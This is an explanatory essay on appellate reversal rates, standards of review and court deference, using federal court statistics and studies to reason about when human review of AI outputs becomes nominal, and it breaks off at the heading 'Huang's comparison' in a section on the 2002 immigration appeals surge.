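# What Reversal Rates and Deference in Appellate Review Predict About Human Oversight of AI

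## What an appeal, an overturn rate and human oversight of AI are

In appellate review, one official checks another's decision and has the power to change it. Courts have done this for centuries, and government agencies that grant benefits or impose penalties have built similar systems. Human oversight of AI has the same basic structure when a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect, since the person can let the output stand or change it. Courts and agencies have recorded how often reviewers change decisions. Those records bear on when a human reviewer of AI exercises independent judgment and when the review is only a formality.

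### Appeals

In the US federal courts, the party that loses at trial can normally take the case to a court of appeals. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, these courts handle more than 50,000 cases a year, and a panel of three randomly assigned judges normally decides each one. The panel hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence, and in more than 80 percent of appeals it works from written arguments alone. The appellant, meaning the side that appeals, has to show that the lower court or agency made an error and that the error affected the result, so a court can find a mistake and still let the decision stand.

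According to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the government may not appeal a verdict of not guilty, so wrongful acquittals never reach appellate judges. This is a small example of a selection effect, the distortion that arises when the reviewed cases are not a random sample of all decisions.

An appeals court can affirm a decision, which leaves it in place, or reverse it, which overturns it. It can also remand the case, which the Judicial Learning Center, an educational site about the courts, describes as returning it to the lower court for further action or a new trial. A New York State Courts guide for people with appeals lists a fourth possibility, modifying the decision. Remands are hard to classify because the lower court may reach the same result the second time. Two statistics on the same court can differ only because one compiler counted remands as reversals and the other did not.

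In many cases, a court that affirms a ruling finds only that it was not bad enough to overturn. The New York guide overstates this when it explains affirming as a finding that the lower court made the right decision. *Deference Mistakes* (2015), by the law professors Masur and Ouellette, collects cases in which later judges made the same mistake, citing a ruling as correct when an earlier court had held only that it was not bad enough to overturn. The difference comes from the standard of review.

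### Standards of review

Deference means letting a decision stand because of who made it, even where the reviewer might have decided otherwise. A standard of review is the legal rule that sets how much deference a reviewer must give the original decision. Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) arranges these standards on a scale from no deference to complete deference.

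De novo review is the least deferential standard. The Ninth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, describes it in its guide to the standards (2022) as considering the matter as if nobody had decided it before. Judges use it for questions of law, such as what a statute means. They review a trial judge's findings of fact for clear error, which means they may reverse only with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. If the judge's account of the evidence is plausible on the whole record, it stands, even if the appellate judges would have weighed the evidence differently. Another federal court of appeals, the Seventh Circuit, has said that a decision must strike it as "wrong with the force of a five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish" before it will reverse, and Masur and Ouellette report that other circuits have adopted the line.

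One veteran's claim illustrates both standards. Joshua Bufkin, who had served in the Air Force, applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. By law, the department must decide for the veteran when the evidence for and against a claim is in "approximate balance". Of four doctors, one diagnosed the disorder, two did not, and one thought the matter debatable. The department found that the evidence was not in balance and refused the claim. In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a reviewing court decides de novo whether the department misunderstood what "approximate balance" means, because that is a legal question. If the veteran instead argues that the department misjudged how the doctors' opinions weighed against each other, as Bufkin in substance did, the court reviews the decision only for clear error.

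Courts usually review facts that an agency has found in a formal proceeding under the substantial evidence standard. The agency needs only such evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), the Supreme Court applied this standard to the case of a Salvadoran man who sought asylum. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and had been targeting him since 2016. The immigration judge believed him but ruled that these facts did not amount to persecution. Even if the appellate judges would have called it persecution themselves, they had to uphold that ruling "unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". The Supreme Court unanimously left the ruling in place.

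The abuse-of-discretion standard applies where the law gives the first judge a range of acceptable choices, such as the length of a prison sentence. One judge might give a burglar four years and another might give five on the same facts, and an appellate court could affirm both. It reverses when the judge applied the wrong law, relied on facts that had no evidence behind them, or made a choice that no one could reasonably justify.

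These standards are only loosely ordered by how much deference they give. Georgetown Law lists clear error under "minimal deference", while the Ninth Circuit calls the same standard "significantly deferential". A former chief judge of the Tenth Circuit, quoted by Masur and Ouellette, said the standard of review "is everything", but the Ninth Circuit's guide lists several cases in which the judges declined to pick a standard because the result would have been the same under any of them.

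### Administrative law judges

Many of the decisions that reach the courts come from government agencies, and an administrative law judge often made them. These judges hear and decide individual disputes, such as a claim for benefits or a proposed penalty. Congress created the post in 1946, and the federal government has about 2,000 of them, according to *Administrative Law Judge Basics* (2024), a bulletin from the Administrative Conference of the United States, an agency that advises other agencies on procedure. The judges can issue subpoenas, put witnesses under oath and question them. They sit without a jury, so they find the facts as well as apply the law, and they set out both in a written decision.

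An administrative law judge may review a decision and then have their own decision reviewed in the same case. Someone refused disability benefits by the Social Security Administration (SSA) can get a new hearing before one of these judges, who decides the claim de novo. If the judge also refuses, the claimant can go to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court. The court again applies the substantial evidence standard. The Ninth Circuit has held that if the evidence allows more than one rational reading, the court must uphold the judge's. A single claim can therefore get a fresh look from the judge and a deferential one from the court, and a low overturn rate would mean something different at each stage.

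### Human oversight of AI

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. Some oversight happens at a distance, as when a developer checks whether a model's accuracy declines over time. The kind closest to an appeal is real-time oversight, where a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. The paper's example is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on one patient.

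Suppose the hospital releases no report until the radiologist has signed it. The radiologist's role is then roughly that of an appellate judge, except that the radiologist reviews every report, including those nobody would have complained about, and no opposing lawyer points out mistakes.

People often call such a reviewer a "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the phrase for an individual involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm, including a person who can only change or approve the outcome. The vocabulary is not settled, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses "over the loop" for approval, "on the loop" for monitoring, and "in the loop" only for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

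Scholars disagree more substantially about whether a person who signs everything counts at all. Crootof and two colleagues deliberately count that person, because they want to study the law as it is, and the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. Other scholars would count only meaningful involvement, as two of the three did in earlier work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a 2026 paper on the EU's AI Act, reads the Act's oversight article as requiring a human who is able to override the system, so mere presence would not be enough. It adds that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can.

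All of these writers worry about nominal review, meaning review that formally takes place but has little or no chance of changing a wrong decision. The reviewer may lack time, information, skill or real authority. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because the humans are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### Deference, habit and bias

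Nominal review and lawful deference can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both leave the decision standing. Lawful deference differs in that a rule requires it for a particular kind of question, usually for a stated reason, such as that the trial judge saw the witnesses and the appellate judges did not. The reviewer also still has work to do. A court applying the substantial-evidence standard, for example, must consider the whole record, including the evidence against the agency's conclusion. One opinion in the Ninth Circuit's guide describes the restraint as binding "even if we might decide otherwise were it left to our independent judgment", which presupposes that the judges have formed a judgment.

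Reviewers also defer out of habit or haste, without a legal rule that tells them to. They let a decision stand because the first decision-maker is usually right, or because they have many more files to review. De novo review is the best place to look for this kind of deference, because the law requires none there and any that occurs must have another source.

People disagree about where the line falls. The two dissenters in *Bufkin v. Collins* thought the majority had misread the statute. They said Congress had amended it in 2002 out of concern that the veterans' court was improperly "rubberstamping" the department's refusals. The majority thought the court was doing the ordinary clear-error review that the law prescribed. Either kind of review could produce the same pattern of affirmances, so counting them could not have settled the dispute.

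Two psychological effects can make reviewers defer without choosing to. One is anchoring, in which a number, answer or draft that people see first pulls their later judgment toward it. An anchored reviewer may sincerely believe their judgment is independent. Researchers detect anchoring by comparing people who saw the first answer with people who did not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 study in which Green and Chen gave participants a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to decide.

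Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It overlaps with anchoring, but a human colleague's draft can also anchor a reviewer. In a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites, 40 clinicians checked knee scans for a torn ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with an AI's assistance. Judging the clinicians as reviewers would require a different figure, the share of the AI's wrong answers that they accepted.

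*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the opposite failure, in which people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. Any measure of review has to account for both failures.

### The overturn rate

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Courts call it the reversal rate, and for an algorithm's recommendations the usual name is the override rate. It is the figure institutions most often have, since it takes only a count of outcomes. It depends on three quantities that they mostly do not have:

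- the error share, *e*: the share of the decisions under review that are in fact wrong;
- the catch rate, *d*: the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns;
- the false-overturn rate, *f*: the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns.

The last two come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who watch for faint signals among noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

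Take *N* decisions. Of these, *e·N* are wrong, and the reviewer overturns a fraction *d* of them, which makes *e·d·N*. The other (1 − *e*)·*N* are correct, and the reviewer overturns a fraction *f* of those. Add the two groups, divide by *N*, and the result is:

**overturn rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f**

One observed number cannot determine three unknowns. In the table, three reviewers each handle 1,000 decisions and have an overturn rate of 3 percent.

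| Error share (*e*) | Catch rate (*d*) | False-overturn rate (*f*) | Decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left standing | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 30 | 170 | 0 |
| 20% | 3% | 3% | 30 | 194 | 24 |

The first reviewer is perfect. The second misses 170 of the 200 wrong decisions. The third is no more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a correct one, and its review does damage because it removes 6 errors and, if each case has only two possible answers, adds 24.

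The overturn rate can also stay steady over time while more wrong decisions get through. If the error share doubles from 10 to 20 percent and the catch rate halves from 30 to 15 percent, the overturn rate stays at 3 percent (with *f* at zero), but the number of wrong decisions that get through rises from 70 to 170 per thousand decisions.

The formula also shows why accuracy alone can justify deference. With two possible answers, review reduces the number of errors only when *e·d* is larger than (1 − *e*)·*f*. Suppose the first decision-maker is wrong 1 percent of the time, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of those errors but also overturns 3 percent of the correct decisions. The overturn rate is then about 3.9 percent, and more than three quarters of the overturned decisions were right, so deferring would leave fewer errors. Whether the first decision-maker is that reliable needs separate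 evidence, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes making such evidence the condition for deference. Under its "deference to audit", courts would respect an agency's AI-assisted decision if the agency could show that it had scrutinised and documented its system.

If *d* and *f* are known and differ, the equation can be solved for *e*, giving *e* = (overturn rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). An organisation can measure *d* by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases, and *f* by using cases whose answers it knows to be correct. If reviewers catch 15 percent of the seeded errors, never overturn a correct case and have an overturn rate of 3 percent, then about 20 percent of the decisions that reach them are wrong. This assumes the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight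 Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test, which checks whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them accurately, with a checklist covering whether they have had training and whether there is a stop button. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls empirical testing a possible "gold standard" but expects lawmakers to be reluctant to require it for every high-risk system, because of the cost.

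The catch rate depends on what counts as "wrong". A court reviewing for clear error will not reverse a finding it considers plausible, even if the judges would have decided differently and the finding may well be mistaken. A court that follows this rule faithfully will have a low catch rate if *e* counts every factual mistake, but may have a high one if *e* counts only reversible errors. For discretionary decisions, there may be no single right answer to measure against. Catch rates can be compared across institutions only if "wrong" means the same thing in each.

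### The inference from courts to AI

Judges have training, independence and a professional duty to decide for themselves. The argument for learning from courts is that if even judges defer under certain conditions, people who review AI under the same conditions will too. These conditions include too many cases, too little time, no opposing side and a draft that is already finished. Here, a reviewer "defers" when the catch rate in the formula falls below what their legal task requires. Following a deferential standard of review does not by itself count.

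The inference needs all of the following premises:

1. Judges and other official reviewers do defer under these conditions, beyond what the law asks of them.
2. The records can show it. A low or falling overturn rate in them reflects a low or falling catch rate, and does not come from better first decisions, a different mix of appeals or a change in the legal standard.
3. The conditions themselves cause the deference, as opposed to something peculiar to courts, such as respect among colleagues.
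4. Reviewers of AI are no better than judges at resisting these conditions.
5. The conditions are the same in the respects that matter. An AI's output gives its reviewer about as much to go on as a lower court's decision gives an appellate judge, and its errors are no easier to see.
6. Nothing in the AI setting makes up for the pressure, such as software that flags doubtful outputs or regular tests with seeded errors.

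## Federal courts of appeals: how often judges overturn judges

In the year to September 2025, the federal courts of appeals reversed 7.9 percent of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Table B-5. U.S. Courts of Appeals*. This figure excludes appeals that ended for procedural reasons, such as a missed deadline. In 2015, fewer than 9 percent of appeals succeeded, according to the office's *Just the Facts* (2016).

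The office's counting method keeps these rates low. If a court affirms part of a ruling and reverses the rest, the office records the appeal as affirmed, and it counts remands separately. Many prisoners who challenge their convictions or sentences need permission to appeal, called a certificate of appealability, and the office counts each refusal as a decision on the merits without a reversal. The last column below therefore compares reversals only with affirmances, leaving out dismissals, remands and refused certificates.

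| Type of appeal, year to September 2025 | Decided on the merits | Reversed | Official rate | Reversals as a share of reversals and affirmances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 6,962 | 521 | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Prisoner petitions, US government a party | 1,444 | 57 | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| Prisoner petitions, other | 3,237 | 151 | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Other civil, US government a party | 1,363 | 155 | 11.4% | 12.9% |
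| Other civil, private parties | 5,602 | 647 | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Bankruptcy | 648 | 28 | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Agency decisions | 2,454 | 152 | 6.2% | 7.0% |

### Why the rates differ by type of case

On the official count, prisoners win less than half as often as other civil appellants. But nearly half of the decisions counted in prisoners' appeals were refusals of permission to appeal. The last column leaves those out, and most of the gap disappears. Prisoners who get a full ruling win almost as often as other appellants. The table doesn't show whether judges refuse permission in the right cases.

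A single court, the D.C. Circuit in Washington, raises the national criminal reversal rate. It reversed 153 of the 176 criminal cases it decided, or 86.9 percent. Two years earlier it had reversed 4 of 40, according to the Administrative Office's Table B-5 for 2023. The office doesn't explain the jump, but the likely reason is President Trump's January 2025 pardon of people convicted over the attack on the Capitol. Their appeals went to this court, and a pardon can end a case without anyone finding a mistake in it. Without the D.C. Circuit, the national criminal rate is 5.4 percent.

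Single courts strongly affect the rates in other rows too. The Second Circuit, in New York, decided 417 of the 648 bankruptcy appeals and reversed one of them. Those appeals look like a large batch of related cases. The other circuits reversed 11.7 percent of their bankruptcy appeals, about the same rate as for other civil appeals. The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, decided just over half of all agency appeals and reversed 4.3 percent of them, while the First Circuit, in New England, reversed 20 of its 59.

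After these corrections, criminal appeals still succeed about half as often as civil ones, probably because of who appeals. Defendants filed 95 percent of the 10,251 federal criminal appeals in 1999, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Criminal Appeals 1999*. Successful appeals that year cut the sentences of 769 prisoners by an average of 51 months. A person facing years in prison has much to gain from even a small chance of success, and often has a publicly funded lawyer. A company that has lost a contract case has to pay its own lawyers to continue, so it has more reason to drop a hopeless appeal.

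Courts also usually defer to an agency's factual findings under the substantial evidence standard, which would lower the overturn rate by narrowing what counts as an error. In many cases someone inside the agency has already reviewed the decision, which would lower the rate further by removing errors before the court sees them.

### The long-run trend

The reversal rate seems to have fallen steeply over a longer period. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) covers about 400,000 appeals from federal trial courts between 1985 and 2020. It counts any change to the trial judge's ruling as a reversal, including partial reversals and remands. By that measure, the rate reached 38 percent in the 1980s and has been under 20 percent since the 1990s.

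Much of this fall may come from a change in the mix of cases. Courts publish the opinions that set precedent and leave routine ones unpublished. In Cohen and Dehejia's data, judges reversed 35 to 37 percent of published cases and only 10 to 12 percent of unpublished ones, and both rates changed little after 2000. The published share fell from a high level in the 1980s to about 30 percent, then to below 20 percent after 2010. That shift would lower the overall reversal rate even if judges treated each kind of case as before.

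Judges handle the average appeal more briefly than they once did. They decided 55.0 percent of appeals without oral argument in 1990 and 76.2 percent in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Table 2.2. U.S. Courts of Appeals*. They left 85.9 percent of their decisions unpublished in 2025, according to the office's *Table B-12. U.S. Courts of Appeals*. Briefer review could lead judges to catch fewer errors, and civil reversals fell in courts that received a surge of immigration appeals after 2002. The national trend alone cannot separate that effect from the effect of a changing mix of cases.

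### How losers and settlements select the cases

Appellate judges review only the decisions that someone appeals. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2009) followed 8,038 civil trials in 46 large counties and found 549 concluded appeals, about 7 for every 100 trials. Of the 40,411 federal appeals that closed in the year to September 2025, more than a third ended without a decision on the merits, because the parties settled, the appellant dropped the appeal or the court dismissed the case on procedural grounds.

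Law professor George Priest and economist Benjamin Klein worked out in 1984 how such choices affect which cases remain. Suppose a plaintiff has won $1 million at trial, an appeal would cost each side $50,000, and a reversal would wipe out the award.

1. Both sides put the chance of reversal at 10 percent. The defendant expects an appeal to cost $950,000, made up of $900,000 in likely damages and $50,000 in fees. The plaintiff expects to end up with $850,000. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off, so they settle.
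2. Now the defendant puts the chance at 30 percent, while the plaintiff still says 10. The defendant expects to pay $750,000 and will offer no more than that. The plaintiff will accept no less than $850,000, and the appeal goes ahead.
3. Lawyers rarely disagree this much about a case that is clearly right or clearly wrong. They disagree about close ones, so close cases make up an unusually large share of what the judges decide.
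4. Suppose the courts then become more deferential. Lawyers on both sides lower their estimates, and appeals that used to be close become hopeless and settle. Others that used to look like certain winners become close and go ahead.

The overturn rate can therefore stay the same even after a real change in how judges review. In *Deference Realities* (2026), Stiglitz says the lesson of Priest and Klein's article is that people litigate the close cases whatever the legal standard. This selection also makes the error share among appealed decisions a poor guide to the error share among all decisions. In the overturn-rate formula, *e* describes only the cases that reach the reviewer.

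The model cannot fully explain reversal rates. If every appeal were a close call, judges would reverse about half of them, but they reverse far fewer. The model fits criminal and prisoner appeals badly, since a convicted person normally cannot settle with the prosecutor and may lose nothing by appealing. Even in private civil cases, where settlement is easy, the reversal rate is only 13 percent on the more generous count.

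### The affirmance effect

The federal courts of appeals almost always affirm, a pattern that Guthrie and George's *The Futility of Appeal* (2005) calls the "affirmance effect". The Supreme Court, by contrast, typically reverses the cases it hears. Selection explains much of this difference. The justices choose their own cases, and one reason to take a case is that the decision below looks wrong, while the courts of appeals have to take what losing parties bring them.

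The paper draws on three fields to explain the effect. Law and economics supplies selection theory. Political science supplies the attitudinal theory, in which judges vote for the outcomes they prefer, and the new institutionalism, which stresses the rules and norms of the court they sit on. The third field is cognitive psychology, from which Guthrie and George take two biases in particular:

- Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. An appellate judge starts with a decision already in place, and affirming keeps it there.
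- Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that comes from acting more severely than equal harm that comes from doing nothing. A judge with this bias would feel worse about overturning a correct ruling than about letting a wrong one stand.

Both would make reviewers overturn fewer decisions, whether right or wrong, so they would lower both the catch rate and the false-overturn rate. Neither is specific to judges. Someone who has to approve an AI's output also starts from an existing answer and can accept it without doing anything further.

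Appellate judges with a strong status quo bias would have a high affirmance rate, but so would unbiased judges who carefully follow the legal rules on harmless errors and deference. The rate would also be high if trial judges were competent and losing parties appealed too often. To show that the bias affects decisions, a researcher would need to vary the starting point, for example by giving some judges a case with a ruling attached and others the same case without one.

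### Defendants' appeals and plaintiffs' appeals

Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg, two law professors at Cornell, tried to infer judges' attitudes by comparing appellants with each other. They matched trial and appeal records for federal tort and contract cases that ended in fiscal years 1988 to 1997. The figures below come from *Reversal Rates After Federal Civil Trials by Jury or Judge*, a set of tables adapted from their work. The reversal rates include partial reversals and remands, so they are higher than the official ones.

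| Type of trial | Defendants' appeals that succeeded | Plaintiffs' appeals that succeeded | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal injury, jury | 31.2% of 369 | 12.4% of 680 | 18.8 |
| Other, jury | 31.1% of 254 | 16.7% of 162 | 14.4 |
| Personal injury, judge | 28.1% of 57 | 12.8% of 148 | 15.2 |
| Other, judge | 21.7% of 254 | 22.4% of 219 | −0.7 |

Across the four groups, defendants succeeded in about 28 percent of their appeals and plaintiffs in about 15 percent. In *Plaintiphobia in the Appellate Courts* (2002), Clermont and Eisenberg report that defendants kept this advantage after controls for the type and complexity of the case, the amount at stake and whether a jury tried it. They suggest that appellate judges wrongly believe trial courts favour plaintiffs, and favour defendants to compensate. The table fits this explanation, because the gap is widest in jury trials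 involving a personal injury, where a judge would most suspect sympathy for the plaintiff, and disappears in judge-tried cases without one.

*Beware of Numbers (and Unsupported Claims of Judicial Bias)* (2002), by D.C. Circuit judge Harry Edwards and Linda Elliott, a lawyer at the same court, rejects the charge. They argue that because a plaintiff has to prove the case, one who loses has usually failed to convince someone about the facts. On appeal, that plaintiff is attacking factual findings, which get deference. Defendants, in Edwards and Elliott's experience, rarely challenge the facts and more often argue that the judge got the law wrong, a question the court reviews de novo. On this account, defendants win more because they bring a kind of claim that the law makes easier to win.

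Their second explanation for why some plaintiffs did well is that plaintiffs outside personal injury may have lawyers with more experience of appeals. They also object that the data record who won but not what either side argued or why cases were settled or withdrawn. The D.C. Circuit itself showed no advantage for defendants.

The burden-of-proof argument is strong and does not assume bias. But Edwards and Elliott offered it as a hypothesis and did not test it, although they thought it would be easy to do so by coding the briefs and opinions and counting how often each side relied on legal claims. They also expected appeals from judges' decisions to succeed more often than appeals from jury verdicts, because a judge gives written reasons that a lawyer can challenge. In the table, however, both kinds of appeal succeeded about 21 percent of the time, and defendants succeeded more often when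 appealing jury verdicts than when appealing judges' decisions.

*Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2015) summarises earlier studies of federal and state courts as showing that defendants fare better on appeal and that appeals courts overturn jury verdicts more often than judges' decisions. It gives the same two possible explanations, judges' attitudes and the selection of cases. Comparisons of override rates are open to the same dispute. If reviewers overturn one group's decisions twice as often as another's, the reviewers may be treating the groups differently, or the groups may be sending them different kinds of case.

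### Does the standard of review change results?

If standards of review work as written, reviewers should overturn fewer decisions under a more deferential standard. Stiglitz tested this on the best-known American example, *Chevron* (1984), in which the Supreme Court told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court abandoned this rule in *Loper Bright* (2024). By the usual account, courts mostly read statutes for themselves before 1937 and deferred to agencies some of the time between 1937 and 1984.

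Earlier studies seemed to show that the rule mattered, but judges have some choice about which standard to cite, and that could also explain the results. Barnett and Walker, whose work Stiglitz reviews, examined 1,327 appeals court cases from 2003 to 2013 and found that agencies won about 20 percentage points more often when the court applied *Chevron* than when it applied a weaker form of deference. If judges cite *Chevron* mainly when they already agree with the agency, agencies will win more often under *Chevron* even if the rule changes nothing.

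Stiglitz avoided this by collecting cases regardless of what they cited. He began with about 465,000 decisions of the courts of appeals and 26,000 of the Supreme Court, going back to 1875. A language model identified roughly 28,000 in which a court had ruled on an agency's reading of a statute. Four law students read hundreds of these cases and recorded whether the court had accepted the agency's view. For the rest, one language model summarised each opinion and a second, trained on the students' answers, classified the summary. The classifier scored 0.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false hits.

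In the courts of appeals, agencies won about 60 percent of the time in all three periods. In the Supreme Court, their success rate fell from about 60 to 50 percent as the official rule became more favourable to them, though the justices' control over which cases they hear makes that decline hard to interpret. Stiglitz also compared the years before and after each change in the rule, using windows of 5 to 40 years. Some comparisons used the same judges before and after, so new appointments could not explain a difference. Around 1937, only one of twenty estimates for the courts of appeals came close to statistical significance. Around 1984, nearly all were indistinguishable from zero.

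A study can also find no effect because it was too weak to detect one. Stiglitz therefore tested whether the data could rule out an effect as large as the average difference between two randomly chosen circuits, which was 12 percentage points for the 1937 change and 5 for *Chevron* (1984). The data for the courts of appeals ruled out an effect that large in all but two of the estimates for 1937 and all but one for *Chevron*.

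Agencies that expect deference may also have taken bolder positions, which lose more often. In Stiglitz's model, a number *x* between 0 and 1 measures how bold a reading is, and each judge rejects readings above a certain limit. If the limits are spread evenly, an agency that wants the boldest reading it can get past a court does best at *x* = 0.5 and wins half its cases. If deference raises every judge's limit by 0.2, an agency that stays at 0.5 wins 70 percent of its cases, but its best choice is now 0.6, where it wins 60 percent. The agency's success rate then rises by 10 percentage points instead of 20, even though every judge defers exactly as much as the rule requires.

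Even if agencies adapted, some effect should remain visible, and Stiglitz notes that estimates were small even in the first years after each change, before agencies had much time to do so. Bias from which agency readings reach a court is harder to dismiss. He guesses that about 20 percent of important readings never do, and that this share changed little. But if it rose from 25 to 40 percent around 1937, the true effect could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise.

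Stiglitz underrates the classifier's mistakes by treating them mainly as noise. Mistakes in sorting wins from losses also make any real difference look smaller. If the classifier mislabelled 15 percent of wins and 15 percent of losses, a true rise of 5 points would show up as 3.5. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of *Chevron* on who wins, but weaker evidence against a small one.

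Stiglitz's own explanation is that judges lack capacity. A judge with a few recent law graduates as assistants cannot re-examine every complex regulation from scratch, whatever the official standard, so the judge will usually accept the agency's view. When judges care strongly about the outcome, they can get around any standard. He proposes testing this explanation on two sudden increases in capacity, the introduction of law clerks for appeals judges in 1930 and a roughly 35 percent increase in judgeships in 1978, but reports no results from either. If he is right, giving an AI's reviewer full authority to decide afresh will achieve little unless the reviewer also has time to use it.

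The reversal rate also depends heavily on which cases are counted. Agencies' 60 percent success rate in Stiglitz's data means they lost about 40 percent of the disputes, yet the official reversal rate for agency appeals is 6.2 percent. Stiglitz's cases are mostly published opinions on what a statute means, while the official figure covers every agency appeal the courts decided, including routine ones about the evidence in a single person's file.

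### Patent claims and informal deference

In patent law, the overturn rate changed while the standard of review stayed the same. A patent ends with numbered claims that define what its owner can stop others from doing. Judges often have to decide what a disputed word in a claim means, which is called claim construction. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit, a specialised court that is not included in the official table. In 1998 that court confirmed that it would review every part of a claim construction de novo, including any factual findings behind it, and it became known for overturning trial judges often.

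In *Informal Deference* (2014), the law professors J. Jonas Anderson and Peter Menell studied the court's claim construction rulings from 2000 to 2011. They found that the reversal rate dropped substantially after *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), in which the Federal Circuit restated how judges should read claims but kept de novo review. They think the appellate judges had begun to defer to trial judges' readings without saying so, which they call informal deference. Another possible cause is that *Phillips* made the method clearer, so trial judges made fewer mistakes. In the formula, informal deference lowers *d* and clearer guidance lowers *e*, and either change reduces the overturn rate.

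The official standard changed in *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015). The two drug companies disagreed about the meaning of "molecular weight" in a patent on a multiple sclerosis drug, and the trial judge had believed Teva's expert on how a chemist would understand the term. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Circuit must review such factual findings for clear error. It kept de novo review for the final meaning of the claim and for any reading based only on the patent and its history at the Patent Office. The Federal Circuit then reconsidered the case under the new standard and again ruled against Teva. Because so many claim disputes depend on the patent's own text, much of the court's work remained subject to de novo review after *Teva*.

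### The panel's party make-up

Since the courts assign judges to appeals almost at random, Cohen and Dehejia could compare how different panels treat similar cases. They labelled each judge by the party of the president who nominated them. They confirmed that all-Republican, mixed and all-Democratic panels received similar kinds of cases from similar kinds of trial judges.

Over the whole period, about 18 percent of appeals led to some change in the ruling, but reversal rates varied by panel. All-Democratic panels were 6.3 percentage points more likely than all-Republican panels to reverse rulings by Republican-nominated trial judges. Among published cases after 2000, the difference was 13.3 points.

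Panels also treated trial judges differently depending on the judge's party, though this effect was smaller and appeared clearly only after 2000. In published cases, all-Democratic panels reversed Republican nominees about 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic nominees, and all-Republican panels reversed Democratic nominees about 1.3 points more often than Republican nominees. Cohen and Dehejia found the effect mainly in politically charged subjects such as abortion and voting rights, which suggests that differences in legal philosophy matter more than party loyalty. The effect also appeared among judges appointed before 2000, so new appointments cannot fully explain it.

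Because cases are assigned to panels at random, the error share is the same, on average, for every kind of panel, so a difference in overturn rates has to come from the reviewers, through *d*, *f* or both. An appeals court's reversal rate therefore depends partly on who sits on it, and a trial judge with many reversals may simply have drawn unsympathetic panels.

The rates do not show which panels are right. Cohen and Dehejia say they do not treat the differences as evidence of incorrect decisions, since judges with different philosophies can disagree in good faith. Two kinds of panel whose rates differ by 6.3 points on comparable cases would reach opposite results in at least 6.3 percent of them. If each case has one right answer, one side would be wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 6.3 percent. The data do not show how to divide that total between them.

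An organisation that assigns AI outputs to human reviewers at random could make the same comparison without knowing the correct answers. A wide spread in override rates would show that the outcome depends on who reviews the output. A narrow spread would be harder to interpret, because reviewers who approve everything also agree with one another.

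## The immigration appeals surge of 2002: what a flood of cases does to review

In 2002, a procedural change at one government agency sent thousands of extra cases to two federal courts of appeals and far fewer to the others. This let researchers compare judges who suddenly had much more work with judges who did not.

### The Board's streamlining

The Board of Immigration Appeals is part of the US Department of Justice. It reviews the decisions of immigration judges, who rule on deportation and asylum. Someone who loses at the Board can ask a federal court of appeals to review the case.

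By early 2002, the Board had a backlog of about 56,000 cases. Attorney General John Ashcroft promised in February to clear it quickly, and in March the Board extended a faster procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals. Under this procedure, one member normally decided each appeal instead of three, and could issue an "affirmance without opinion", which upheld the immigration judge's decision without giving reasons.

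*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) reports that the Board doubled its output almost at once. It upheld more deportations than before, and more than half of its decisions were summary orders that gave no reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these orders whether single members working fast missed mistakes that three would have caught, or whether the backlog contained many weak appeals.

People who lost at the Board also went on to federal court more often. By law, each case goes to the court of appeals for the region where the immigration judge handled it. About three quarters of the people in the surge had their cases in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, or the Ninth, which includes California. Agency appeals filed in the Second Circuit, nearly all of them about immigration, rose from 237 in 2001 to 2,784 in 2005, and those in the Ninth rose from 1,054 to 6,870 (Newman,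 2017, *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*). The surge raised each court's total caseload by more than 40 percent. A staff attorney at the Second Circuit described offices so full of briefs that only narrow paths led to the desks.

### Huang's comparison

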